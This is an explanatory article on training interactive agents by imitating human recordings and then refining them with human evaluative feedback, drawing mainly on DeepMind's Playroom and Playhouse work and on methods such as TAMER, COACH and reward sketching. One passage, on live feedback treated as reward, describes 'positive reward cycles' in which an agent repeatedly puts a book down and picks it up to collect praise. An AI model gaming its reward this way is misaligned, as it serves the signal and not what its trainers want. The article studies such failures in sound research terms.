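# Learning from human evaluative feedback after imitation: what it adds to an agent and where it is needed

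## How agents learn by copying people, and what evaluative feedback is

Learning from human evaluative feedback is a way to train an artificial agent, a program that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. People watch what the agent does and judge how good it was, and a training algorithm makes the behaviour they approved of more likely. Researchers mostly use this method after the agent has learned by imitation, from recordings of people doing the kind of thing it will have to do. Between 2020 and 2022, the Interactive Agents Team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used both methods to train agents in a simulated house full of toys and furniture, and explained in unusual detail why an agent might need both.

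Suppose a person in that house types a request to pick up the book from the floor and put it on the blue bookshelf. The agent controls a virtual robot. It receives a stream of images and the typed words, and many times a second it chooses where to look and whether to step, grab or speak. Its *policy* is the function that gives the probability of each action in each situation, where the situation includes everything the agent has seen and read so far. When the book is in view and the agent hasn't yet carried out the request, a useful policy puts most of the probability on moving towards the book.

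One way to get such a policy is to copy people. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task: the images on the screen, the words in the chat, and the keys and mouse movements at each step. *Behavioural cloning* (BC) trains a policy to predict the action the person took in each recorded situation. *Reinforcement learning* can train a policy without demonstrations. The agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, for how well they went. Training then raises the probability of the actions that led to more reward.

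A programmer could write the reward for the book task by hand, as a check on whether the book is on the right shelf. Most of what people ask for in a house is hard to specify this way. *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (DeepMind, 2022) gives the example of a request to put a ball close to a box. The ball is as close as it can get when it is inside the box, but the speaker probably wanted it next to the box.

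### The cloning loss

A loss is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For behavioural cloning, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2020), in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the team's first paper, wrote it as

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\ln \pi_\theta(a_{n,t}\mid o_{n,\le t})$$

Here θ is the neural network's adjustable parameters, π with subscript θ is the policy, and B is the number of recordings in the batch. The symbol o is everything the person had observed up to step t of recording n, and a is the action the person then took. The formula takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to each of the person's actions, adds these values up over time, and averages the totals over the recordings. An action that the policy gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one that it gave a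 probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

The team derived this expression from the broader aim of making the recorded human streams of observations and actions as probable as possible under the policy. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare the policy's distribution with the human one, averaging over what people did. The variability of the people and the terms for how the room responds to an action do not depend on θ, so they can be dropped, which leaves only the logarithms of the action probabilities.

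Under this formula, the agent learns without acting, so it avoids trial and error but misses anything it might have discovered that way. The sum also has no term for whether the book reached the shelf, so a fumbled attempt counts as an example to copy just as a neat one does.

### The Playroom and the Playhouse

Language models can imitate the large amount of text already on the internet. There was no comparable collection of recordings of people helping each other around a house, so the team had to create one from which to clone an agent. This *human interaction dataset* consists of recordings of people instructing and helping each other.

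The first setting, in 2020, was the Playroom, a 3D environment in a commercial game engine. It had L-shaped rooms that blocked lines of sight, and toys, furniture and household objects whose positions changed between episodes. Two people played at a time. The *setter* gave an instruction or asked a question, and the *solver* carried it out or answered. Each round began with a prompt that only the setter saw, such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects". The setter then explored the room and improvised a request to suit what was there. The team wrote 24 basic prompts and up to ten modifiers for them, such as a suggestion to refer to objects by colour.

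The team called this arrangement language games. It was a compromise between free play, in which people might have settled into a few habits and skipped the simple skills that adults take for granted, and full scripts, which would have required the researchers to foresee every behaviour worth having. Prompts fixed the kind of task and left the wording and details to the players, who produced 320,144 distinct setter utterances over 610,608 episodes. At an average of 55 seconds each, the episodes total a little over a year of play, which agrees with DeepMind's 2020 announcement of the work. The paper's figure is about two years, perhaps because it counts both players' time.

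In 2021 the team moved to the Playhouse, which joined several rooms (a living room, a pantry, a bathroom) and rearranged them for each episode. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues recorded 275,676 episodes for training and 34,399 for testing (*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, 2021). Each lasted five minutes and contained about four instructions on average. The reported 2.94 years of play covers both sets; the training episodes alone total about 2.6 years. A typical exchange took 39 seconds. Setters used about eight words at a time and solvers two.

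The requests had also become harder. One setter asked whether there was a blue duck in a room with no furniture. Another, playing without a specific prompt, told the solver to knock a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled near the clock.

In the team's data, players were idle for 69% of the time on average. The cloning loss counts waiting as an action, so a good deal of what the agent learns to predict is inaction.

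### Demonstrations, corrections and evaluations

Suppose a person wants an agent to put a book on a blue shelf. The person can steer the agent through the task and record it, which is a *demonstration*. The person can also let the agent try and, if it drops the book beside the shelf, take over the controls and put the book where it belongs, which is a *correction*. Or the person can note that the drop was a mistake without fixing it, which is an *evaluation*. *Evaluative feedback* is a person's judgement of how good some behaviour was, given without showing what the agent should have done.

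Demonstrations and corrections differ in whether they depend on something the agent has done. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as a reference for good behaviour that a person supplies independently of any attempt by the agent. In a correction, the person changes an imperfect attempt into one they prefer. A correction therefore provides both a judgement that the attempt was worth changing and an example of something better, while an evaluation provides only a judgement.

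Of the three, evaluation usually gives the agent the least information per act. An agent that learns that dropping the book was bad still has to find out by trying what would have been good. But evaluation demands less of the person. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a trainer who can't perform a task because it is too difficult will often still recognize good performance. The survey adds that even where people can demonstrate a task, adding evaluations may help the agent outperform the demonstrator, which copying alone gives little reason to expect.

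Judgements also suit cases where the right answer is a matter of taste. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner et al., 2024) gives the example of a household robot that arrives trained but still has to learn where its new owners like to keep their things. It can't learn this from recordings from other households. Its owners can show it where things go, or they can comment on what it does.

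Researchers often use these terms more loosely than defined here. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) divides feedback into evaluative and corrective kinds, so "feedback" alone can mean either. It also counts both a judgment of a single attempt and a preference between two attempts as evaluations. Comparisons between two outputs have become the usual form of feedback for language models, and many people treat them as the whole of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Metz and colleagues consider them a very limited way for people to express what they want.

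For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind collected all three kinds of data. Recordings of people playing with people served as demonstrations. In some sessions, a second person watched the agent, took control of its robot when it was failing, and handed control back afterwards. Raters also went through recorded episodes and attached a positive or negative *mark* to the moments where the solver had made progress or gone wrong.

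### Why imitation comes first

People can judge behaviour that they can't demonstrate, but DeepMind reported a practical reason for agents to copy people first instead of improving an untrained policy on judgements alone. Without the imitation phase, agents move at random and speak nonsense, and people can hardly interact with them, let alone give them feedback.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives the more careful version of the argument. The unpredictability of a judgement limits how much information it can carry about the agent's behaviour. When an agent succeeds half the time, each judgement of success or failure carries up to one bit. When it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the limit falls to about 0.011 bits, because the rater says "failure" almost every time, whatever the agent did. A person would have to watch about a thousand attempts, on average, to see one success.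 Raters could instead compare two failures and say which was less bad. The team granted that this gives some direction for improvement, but expected progress to stall early and take a great deal of human time.

They backed this with a result from reinforcement learning theory, the performance difference lemma:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi} = \sum_{s} \pi^*(s) \sum_{a} \left(\pi^*(a\mid s) - \pi(a\mid s)\right) Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

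The left side is the gap in average value between an expert policy π* and the agent's policy π. On the right, Q is the value the agent would get by taking action a in state s. The sum weights each state by how often the *expert* visits it, so the gap depends on how the agent behaves in states a competent person would reach, such as standing in front of the blue shelf with the book in hand. An untrained agent almost never reaches those states, so nobody can judge what it does in them, and it can't learn to do better. To perform well, it would have to visit them often, which already amounts to performing well.

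If the agent's action probabilities equal the expert's in the expert's states, every term on the right of the same formula is zero, whatever the reward is. Cloning aims to match those probabilities, using recordings of expert states. It produces a *behavioural prior*, a broad but unrefined competence that gives people something to judge. The 2021 paper added that people will be more inclined to keep interacting with an agent that shows at least rudimentary intelligence.

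This argument is about efficiency, and the team did not test it directly by having people train an agent from scratch. The nearest experiment in the 2020 paper used a different kind of learned reward, which scored how closely the agent's behaviour resembled that of the people in the recordings. On a simple task, putting a given object on a bed, an agent trained on that reward without cloning never improved on its random starting point. Adding the same reward to cloning gave reasonable results. This supports the argument only indirectly, because a resemblance score is not a person's judgement.

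### What imitation leaves out

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* argues for imitation but describes its main weakness in the closing discussion. The paper says that imitation alone does not distinguish human skill from human error, or what is desirable from what is counterproductive. The recordings of people also contained misspellings, clumsiness and lapses of attention. Removing these and producing agents with "mastery and grace" would, according to the paper, take further techniques, including "adaptation from human evaluative feedback".

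In 2020 this was still an untested proposal. The resemblance reward could not, in principle, fill the gap, because an agent that is clumsy in the way people typically are still resembles people. However, the team had asked raters to label episodes as successes or failures, and had trained networks to predict those labels. They intended these networks mainly for evaluating agents, but noted that one might eventually train an agent directly on such a network's output.

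The next two papers followed that plan in order. In *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) enlarged the environment and the dataset, and simplified the training to cloning plus one auxiliary objective (deciding whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode). They said they were leaving feedback for later. In the 2022 paper, people interacted with the cloned agent and raters marked its behaviour. A network learned to predict the marks, and the agent then learned from that network's output through reinforcement learning.

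Parts of this set-up remain in use. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained an agent for 3D games, built on the company's Gemini model. The training environments included the Playhouse, and some of the demonstrations came from setter–solver play. As before, the agent learned first by copying and then by reinforcement learning. The reward in the second stage came from tasks whose success a program can verify, while the team used people's ratings to evaluate agents and calibrate reward models.

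## Why imitation copies errors along with skill

The DeepMind team's claim that imitation does not separate skill from error is about the training objective, so a reader can check it by examining that objective before looking at any agent.

### What a perfect copy does

In any one situation, the average cloning loss over many recordings splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a \pi^*(a\mid o)\,\ln \pi_\theta(a\mid o) = H\left[\pi^*(\cdot\mid o)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi^*(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\right]$$

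Here π* is the distribution of people's actions in situation o. Its entropy, H, measures how much those actions varied, and training cannot change it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between people's behaviour and the policy's. This is the *forward* KL, which averages over people's actions rather than the agent's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy assigns every action the same probability as people did. Minimising the cloning loss therefore means minimising the forward KL. With unlimited recordings and a large enough network, the best possible imitator shows each behaviour exactly as often as people did.

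Suppose people shelving a book do each step cleanly 80% of the time, fumble and recover 15% of the time, and grab the wrong object 5% of the time. A policy with the same probabilities has an average loss of 0.61 per step. A policy that is clean 98% of the time and makes each mistake 1% of the time would be a much better helper, but its loss is 0.94, so imitation training would move it back towards the human error rates. A policy that never made either mistake would have an infinite loss, because it would assign zero probability to actions in the recordings.

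If the job has four steps, each with an independent 80% chance of going cleanly, a perfect copy and the people it copied both get through all four cleanly 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. If instead one person in five were clumsy throughout and the rest never slipped, 80% of episodes would be clean. A policy that takes the whole episode so far into account would copy that pattern too, and stay clumsy after a clumsy start.

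This is widely accepted among people who work on imitation. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write that people are often confused about how an agent that mimics an expert could outperform that expert. They answer that researchers don't generally intend it to. They mention exceptions, including methods that reduce the expert's influence where the demonstrations seem unreliable. But such methods need some way to tell which demonstrations are unreliable, and the cloning loss doesn't provide one.

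The loss also gives every step of an episode the same weight. The team's agents chose actions 15 times a second, so a typical 39-second exchange in the Playhouse contains nearly 600 steps, and letting go of the book above the shelf is one of them. Players were idle during most of the others. In the earlier Playroom recordings, episodes averaged 55 seconds and setters took an average of 26 seconds to look around and pose a task, so solvers spent nearly half of a typical episode waiting.

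When a policy learns to put a book on a shelf by imitation, waiting adds little to the loss once the policy predicts it well. But if the policy predicts a glance at the wall and a grab equally badly, both add the same amount to the loss, even though only the grab affects whether the book reaches the shelf.

### Sampling at low temperature

The best reply to the argument so far is that an agent that has learned people's probabilities can adjust them before acting. People who run language models often do this by sampling at a low *temperature*. They raise each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to one. The probabilities stay the same at τ = 1, and as τ falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely action approaches one.

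At a temperature of 0.5, this squares the probabilities. In the book example, 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 become 0.64, 0.0225 and 0.0025, so the clean share is 96% after rescaling. Over four independent steps, the agent is clean 86% of the time, about twice as often as the people it learned from. The mistakes became rarer without anyone judging them, because they were in the minority.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when an imitator can outperform every expert in its training data. They proved that it can't when it samples at temperature 1 and every expert is equally likely to have supplied any given example. A perfect imitator's policy is then the average of the experts' policies, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best expert's.

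Low temperature acts as a majority vote among the experts. If always taking the most probable action earns more than the best expert does, then every sufficiently low temperature beats that expert too. Zhang and colleagues proved that this happens with a single expert who is right apart from random slips. It also happens with a group in which each expert is good at one part of the problem and guesses elsewhere. (Their formula for temperature differs slightly from the usual one given above, but has the same limit at zero.)

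Researchers trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of chess games from Lichess, an online chess server. Each model trained only on games by players rated up to a chosen limit. The models received the moves and results, but never the board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

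Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the first of these models, the near-zero temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that Stockfish ranked best rose from about 23% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues explain that a weak player may play reasonably well until making one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders and leaves the good moves.

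There is an exception to the claim that imitation can't distinguish skill from error. When good choices are more common than any particular bad one, how often people make a choice can indicate how good it is.

### When the majority is wrong, or waiting

Suppose 60% of people drop a book onto the shelf from above and 40% lay it down. An agent that copies them perfectly drops it 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to 69%, and lowering it to zero raises it to 100%. Lowering the temperature removed the fumbles, but here it makes the bad habit more frequent, because the recordings show only which choice was more common.

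In the chess experiment, the vote did not help a third model, which was trained on players rated up to 1500 and did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less varied play. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player with added noise, while a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player with added noise. In positions that recurred often, moves did vary less in the data with higher rating limits. The explanation is plausible but not established, because the measurement leaves out most positions in the middle of a game, which occur only once. The team also points out that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

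In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed this up with simulated experts who wrote short texts about a fictional network of facts. Each expert was right about some facts and wrong about the rest. When 100 experts were each right about only 20% of the facts and made their errors independently, a language model trained on their texts answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. Abreu and colleagues note that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions, which a majority vote can't correct.

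They found another way for an imitator to do better than its sources. It works when people mostly contribute on subjects they know about. For two experts a and b, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\left(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b)\right)\left(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x)\right)\right]>0$$

where the first bracket is how much better a is than b on question x, and the second is how much more likely it is that a text about x came from a. On average, whoever knows more about a question must also write more about it. In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own subjects.

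The Playroom procedure did not sort people this way. Solvers attempted whatever the setter asked, so people who were good at stacking blocks were not asked to do it more often than people who were bad at it.

Low temperature causes a further problem for an agent that acts over many steps, because each choice affects the next. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes a synthetic task in which a model has to choose the right branches of a graph. When the model always took its most probable option, it reached 15.0% accuracy. Once it had taken a wrong branch, it gave that branch a higher probability than any other single option, so it chose the same branch again and went round in loops. At temperature 1, it reached 79.8% accuracy.

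Lowering the sampling temperature isn't a safe general cure for copied errors. In household recordings, the most common action at a given moment is often to wait. Suppose people who have just heard a request have a 10% chance of starting to move at each step. At 15 steps a second, an agent that copies them perfectly starts after two thirds of a second on average. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance falls to 1.2% per step and the average wait grows to about five and a half seconds. At zero, the agent never moves. A policy that keeps track of how long it has waited would be less affected.

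Inverse reinforcement learning is another way for an agent to surpass its demonstrators. It tries to infer what they wanted, then trains the agent to pursue that. The team gives the example of copying a very talented Go player. If the inferred reward is restricted to depend only on the end of the game, it will amount to winning, and the agent can then learn more about Go through trial and error than the recorded games contain. But a researcher has to know in advance that only the end of the game matters, and that kind of knowledge is missing for a request to put a ball close to a box.

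### Mistakes that nobody demonstrated

A cloned agent also makes mistakes that it didn't copy from anyone, and these need different remedies.

The cloning loss averages over situations that people reached. Once the agent acts for itself, its own actions affect what it observes next. A slight wrong turn can leave it pressed against a wall, holding a book, in a position that no solver in the recordings was ever in. The recordings contain no example of what to do there, so the agent is likely to go wrong again. This difference between the situations in the recordings and those the agent reaches by its own actions is called *distribution shift*.

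When an agent imitates a person, one mistake can spoil every step after it. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound on the resulting shortfall in performance that grows with εT², where ε is the rate at which the agent departs from what the person would have done and T is the number of steps in the episode. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the shortfall would grow in proportion to εT. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* cites the εT² bound to explain how a cloned policy can "run off the rails".

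An agent that makes one mistake per thousand steps makes 0.6 mistakes on average in a 600-step episode. It loses an average of 0.6 of a step if it recovers from each mistake at once, but about 150 steps, or a quarter of the episode, if it never recovers from its first mistake. Assuming it never recovers is pessimistic for a room full of toys, where an agent that has turned the wrong way can often turn back.

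An agent that copied human behaviour perfectly would have an ε of zero and no distribution shift, but it would still repeat the demonstrators' mistakes. Perfect demonstrators would leave no mistakes to copy, but their recordings wouldn't show how to recover from one, so an imperfect agent would have no example to follow after its first slip. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* notes that good demonstrations should include corrective behaviour. Filtering out every clumsy episode would therefore remove useful examples of recovery.

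In 2020 the team dealt with distribution shift through *adversarial imitation*, the method behind the resemblance reward mentioned earlier. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish recordings of people from recordings of the agent, and rewards the agent when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as human. Since the agent earns this reward by acting in the environment, it can learn to return from unfamiliar situations to familiar ones. But because the method rewards resemblance, it doesn't correct the fumbles the agent copied from people.

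Other mistakes come from weak perception. The 2020 team trained one agent by cloning alone and had it play the setter. Only 24% of the coloured objects it mentioned were in the room, compared with 87% for people. The figure rose to 66% when the team added two *auxiliary losses*, extra objectives that mainly train the agent's vision. One, which the team kept in 2021, trained the agent to match images to instructions. The other trained it to recognise which coloured objects were in view.

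An agent may also have too few recordings to learn from. On the team's programmed tests, each doubling of the dataset raised performance by roughly the same amount. In 2021, the agent couldn't follow a command to clear a surface, a task absent from its training data. About one hour of demonstrations brought it close to its best performance on that task.

The agents didn't need an example of everything, though. In 2020 the team removed all 23,000 episodes that contained an orange duck, but kept other ducks and other orange objects. An agent trained on the rest could lift an orange duck, or say what colour it was, almost as well as one trained on all the data.

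In principle, better perception, more recordings and practice in the environment could remove all of these failures without anyone judging the agent. They would make the agent behave more like the people it imitates, including making the mistakes they make.

### How much of the 2020 gap was copied

The success rates in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* give some idea of how much copied error mattered in practice. Raters watched recordings of solvers and judged whether each had done what the setter asked. To test each agent, the team replayed human setters' actions from held-out episodes and collected about 10,000 judged episodes. *Setter replay*, the last addition in the table, is a training method that used a recorded room and a recorded human setter in half of the solver's practice episodes. The team added it because the setter agent's instructions were useless early in training.

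| Solver | Episodes judged successful |
|---|---|
| Cloning, with no vision | 2.27% |
| Cloning alone | 20.12% |
| Cloning and auxiliary losses | 37.28% |
| The same, with adversarial imitation | 46.80% |
| The same, with setter replay | 57.02% |
| People | over 90% |

The agent trained by plain cloning failed in about 80% of episodes, while people failed in fewer than 10%. Even if the agent had copied every human failure, about 70 of those 80 percentage points would be its own failures. The human figure probably overstates how often people failed, because raters didn't always agree. About 12% of individual judgements of human solvers differed from the majority verdict on the same episode.

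The improvements support the same conclusion. The success rate nearly tripled even though all the agents learned from the same recordings, with the same human errors. The largest single gain, 17 points, came with the auxiliary losses, which contain no information about whether an episode went well. When people played live with the best agent, raters judged 59.01% of interactions successful, so the result doesn't depend much on the replayed setters.

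The paper's simple task of putting a requested object on a bed comes close to a direct test of whether an agent's errors are copied from people. The team trained an agent by cloning alone on 40,498 human episodes, all selected because they succeeded. The agent still seemed to pick up objects at random and put them on the bed. It can't have copied that from the people, who had all chosen the right object.

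So in 2020, copied failures explain little of the gap between agents and people, but they matter more as imitation improves. The best agent fails 43% of the time and people fail just under 10% of the time, so copied failures could account for nearly a quarter of that agent's failures. They would account for all of a perfect imitator's failures.

These figures count only failures, and a success label doesn't record how the task was done. Someone who drops the book twice and takes a minute to shelve it gets the same label as someone who shelves it neatly in ten seconds. In the book example, a fumble still ends in success, and only taking the wrong object counts as a failure. Over four steps, a perfect copy would then succeed 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time but be clean only 41% of the time, so its success rate would miss most of the copied clumsiness.

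A solver may still succeed despite making the slips that the team complained of in 2020. The team's raters recorded when each successful episode first succeeded, which would give some measure of slowness, but the published comparison uses only success and failure. We therefore can't tell from the results how much inelegant behaviour the agents picked up from people.

The team also reported that when the best agent failed, it often did something close to what the setter had asked, so they considered it a good candidate for improvement through human feedback. Someone judging an agent's behaviour can mark down a mistake whether or not the agent copied it.

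### Validation loss as a guide

Researchers usually check a cloned policy by its *validation loss*, the cloning loss on recordings kept out of training. A lower value means the policy predicts human actions better. The agent with the lowest validation loss may not be the most useful, however, because copying people well is not the same as helping them well.

In a 2020 study, the two agents trained with adversarial imitation predicted the movements of human solvers less accurately than the two trained without it, but they did better on the programmed tests and raters judged them successful more often. The team concluded that validation loss was an unreliable guide to how well agents perform tasks.

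The 2021 agents, which had no adversarial training, showed the same problem. The team found that some changes to the network improved its predictions but made its behaviour worse, while models that had drastically overfitted (learned the training recordings too closely to predict new ones well) could perform better. The team also tried *early stopping*, a standard precaution that ends training when validation loss is lowest. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* reports that agents stopped at that point did worse "without exception" than agents trained for longer, both on programmed tests and in interactions with people, across all the model and dataset sizes the team tried.

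The imitation loss may be a poor measure of task success because it averages over every recorded moment, most of them idle, and measures predictions only in situations that people reached. An agent that walks around the left side of a table where the person went right adds to the loss at every step, even though it still delivers the book. The loss can also be low for an agent that fails to shelve the book, because missing the grab counts little against hundreds of idle moments predicted perfectly.

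The team called the mismatch particularly troublesome because they trained their agents on the loss but cared about human judgement. They wrote that the two measures should ideally be the same.

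## How people's judgements of an agent are collected

To train an agent on human judgement, researchers have to decide what the person judging it sees, what they enter, and how the algorithm should interpret it. Someone who presses a "good" key as an agent picks up a book might mean that picking up the book is worth something in itself, that it was the right thing to do, or that it was better than what the agent usually does. Each interpretation leads to a different training algorithm.

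### Judging an agent while it acts

In the simplest arrangement, a person watches the agent live and presses a key to judge it. *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) used this method to train the controller of a simulated artificial arm, which moved its elbow and wrist in response to electrical signals recorded from a person's muscles. The trainer saw the arm with its target position drawn over it, and could press a key to give a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. If the trainer pressed nothing, the reward was zero.

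The algorithm treated these numbers as ordinary reward and learned to maximise their total over time, counting later rewards slightly less. With less than ten minutes of a user's time, the controller learned to keep the arm close to its targets for most of a test on new recordings from the same person.

An agent that maximises total praise may collect it in unwanted ways. If a trainer praises it for picking up a book, it can put the book down and pick it up again. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note that earlier researchers often ran into such "positive reward cycles" when they treated feedback as reward.

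Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, collected people's judgements during training with TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). In one test, people trained an agent to play Tetris. While each piece fell, the trainer judged where the previous one had landed, pressing "p" for approval or "n" for disapproval, and pressing repeatedly to make the judgement stronger. The agent learned to predict the feedback for each possible placement and chose the placement it predicted would be rated highest.

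A TAMER agent does not add up future feedback. Knox and Stone argued that it doesn't need to, because an attentive trainer already considers the consequences of a move when judging it. The trainer can give an "n" as soon as a piece leaves a hole, even if the hole does no harm for another ten moves.

Researchers disagree about what to call this interpretation. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists TAMER as treating feedback as value, while the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) lists it as treating feedback as reward. Both descriptions fit, because the agent learns to predict the feedback as it might a reward but looks no further ahead than the next judgement, which makes sense only if that judgement already reflects the action's long-term value.

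*Deep TAMER* (2017) replaced the original TAMER's linear model with a deep neural network. Nine people used the new version to train agents to play the video game Bowling from screen images. All nine succeeded within 15 minutes, and six of the agents played better than their trainers.

### When the same action earns praise and then blame

TAMER works best if a trainer's opinion of an action stays the same. Knox and Stone suspected that it doesn't, because trainers probably expect more as the agent improves. They even encouraged this by telling the Tetris trainers that they could give less praise until the agent did what they wanted, and then reward it heavily.

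MacGlashan and colleagues tested the suspicion with participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step the dog took, the participant moved a slider between −50 and +50, whose labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

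The researchers scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two episodes, one group saw the dog walk straight through the green squares, another saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and a third saw it take the best route. In the third and last episode, every group saw it take the safe but roundabout route.

The first step of the last episode was identical for everyone. People whose dog had previously crossed the green squares gave that step +9.8 on average. Those who had already seen the roundabout route twice gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had taken the best route gave it −10.8. The experiment covers one step in one small grid, and the researchers had told participants in advance how good their dog was, which may have encouraged them to judge improvement. But it shows that people can praise or punish the same action depending on what they expect.

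MacGlashan and colleagues therefore proposed that feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

As before, Q is the value of taking action a in state s, and V is the average value of the actions the policy would choose in that state. The advantage, Q − V, measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

Suppose missing the shelf is worth 0, dropping the book onto it is worth 0.6, and laying it down is worth 1. For an agent that nearly always misses, a drop has an advantage of about +0.6. Once the agent nearly always lays the book down, the same drop has an advantage of about −0.4, and laying the book down has an advantage near zero because it is what the agent usually does. This would explain why trainers give less feedback as training goes on, though fatigue could also be the reason.

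The resulting algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback. If the trainer enters nothing, the policy doesn't change. TAMER also ignores missing feedback, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

Live feedback typically arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event the person is reacting to. DeepMind's household agents take 15 actions a second, so at that rate the feedback comes 3 to 12 actions late. COACH corrects for this by applying each judgement to the action taken a fixed time earlier. The best delay depends on the task and the trainer. It was 0.2 seconds in the original work and just over a second in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which adapted COACH to deep neural networks.

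### Comparing two recordings

People who judge a recording can pause and go back, so their reaction time matters much less. They can also watch two recordings and choose the better one. Paul Christiano and colleagues used such comparisons in deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Researchers usually assume that people choose the recording with the higher utility, meaning the one that is worth more to them. People don't have to score either recording, so they don't need to decide whether to deduct two points or five for a fumble.

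Comparisons work well for text because a language model can answer the same prompt twice. DeepMind's team found them hard to use for open-ended play in the Playhouse, where two episodes usually differ in rooms, dialogue and tasks. Suppose an agent takes a minute to bring a duck from the bedroom in one recording, and correctly says that a sofa is blue in another. A rater may prefer the second because the request was easier or the room tidier, rather than because the agent did better. Each five-minute episode also contains several requests, and the agent may do well on some and badly on others.

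Researchers could set up the same room twice and ask a person to repeat an interaction. This is possible in a simulator, but restoring a real robot's surroundings is often difficult or tedious. Long interactions also diverge even when they start from the same point. If the agent asks "which duck?" in one attempt and fetches the wrong duck in the other, the person will respond differently, and the two recordings will soon stop being comparable.

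### Drawing a curve and labelling an episode

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, found a way to get comparisons from a single recording. They were training a robot arm on tasks such as stacking a green object on a red one. An annotator moved through a video of an attempt, usually 20 seconds long, and drew a curve showing, on a scale from 0 to 1, how close the robot was to finishing at each moment. The top band of the scale was for frames in which the robot had achieved the goal. One person could annotate hundreds of frames a minute this way.

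Annotators largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better, but they often used the scale differently. One person might draw a firm grasp at 0.3 and another at 0.6. Cabi and colleagues therefore used the curves to tell which of two moments in the same episode was better, and which moments counted as success. They trained their reward model, the network that predicts human judgements, on this information rather than training it to reproduce the heights of the curves.

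Reward sketching suits tasks in which people can reliably compare two moments. Cabi and colleagues note that it would be hard to use for walking, which repeats the same movements, or for tasks where variable speed matters.

Raters can also give one verdict for a whole attempt, as they did for the success rates in DeepMind's 2020 work. The same team later described a faster version for comparing agents in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022). They replayed the beginning of a recorded interaction, let the agent take over, and recorded what it did. Raters then placed a single marker at the first moment of success or failure. Every agent continued from the same situations, so differences in rooms and requests no longer distorted the ranking.

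This took less than a sixth of the human hours needed for live evaluation, in which people played about 2,200 five-minute episodes with each agent, or roughly 183 hours. But a success label is a coarse training signal, because an agent that carries the book to the shelf and drops it at the last moment gets the same label as one that never moves.

### Marking progress in the Playhouse

To collect feedback for training agents in 2022, the team asked raters to mark individual moments within an episode. The team wanted judgements that were more detailed than a success label and did not require two similar recordings.

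Raters saw a recording from the solver's point of view, together with the dialogue. They moved the mouse left and right to scan through it, and clicked to place a positive or negative mark at any moment they chose. The written instructions in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gave two reasons for each kind of mark:

- A positive mark was for completing an instruction, or for doing something that brought the solver closer to completing it.
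- A negative mark was for a clear mistake, or for doing something irrelevant to the instruction.

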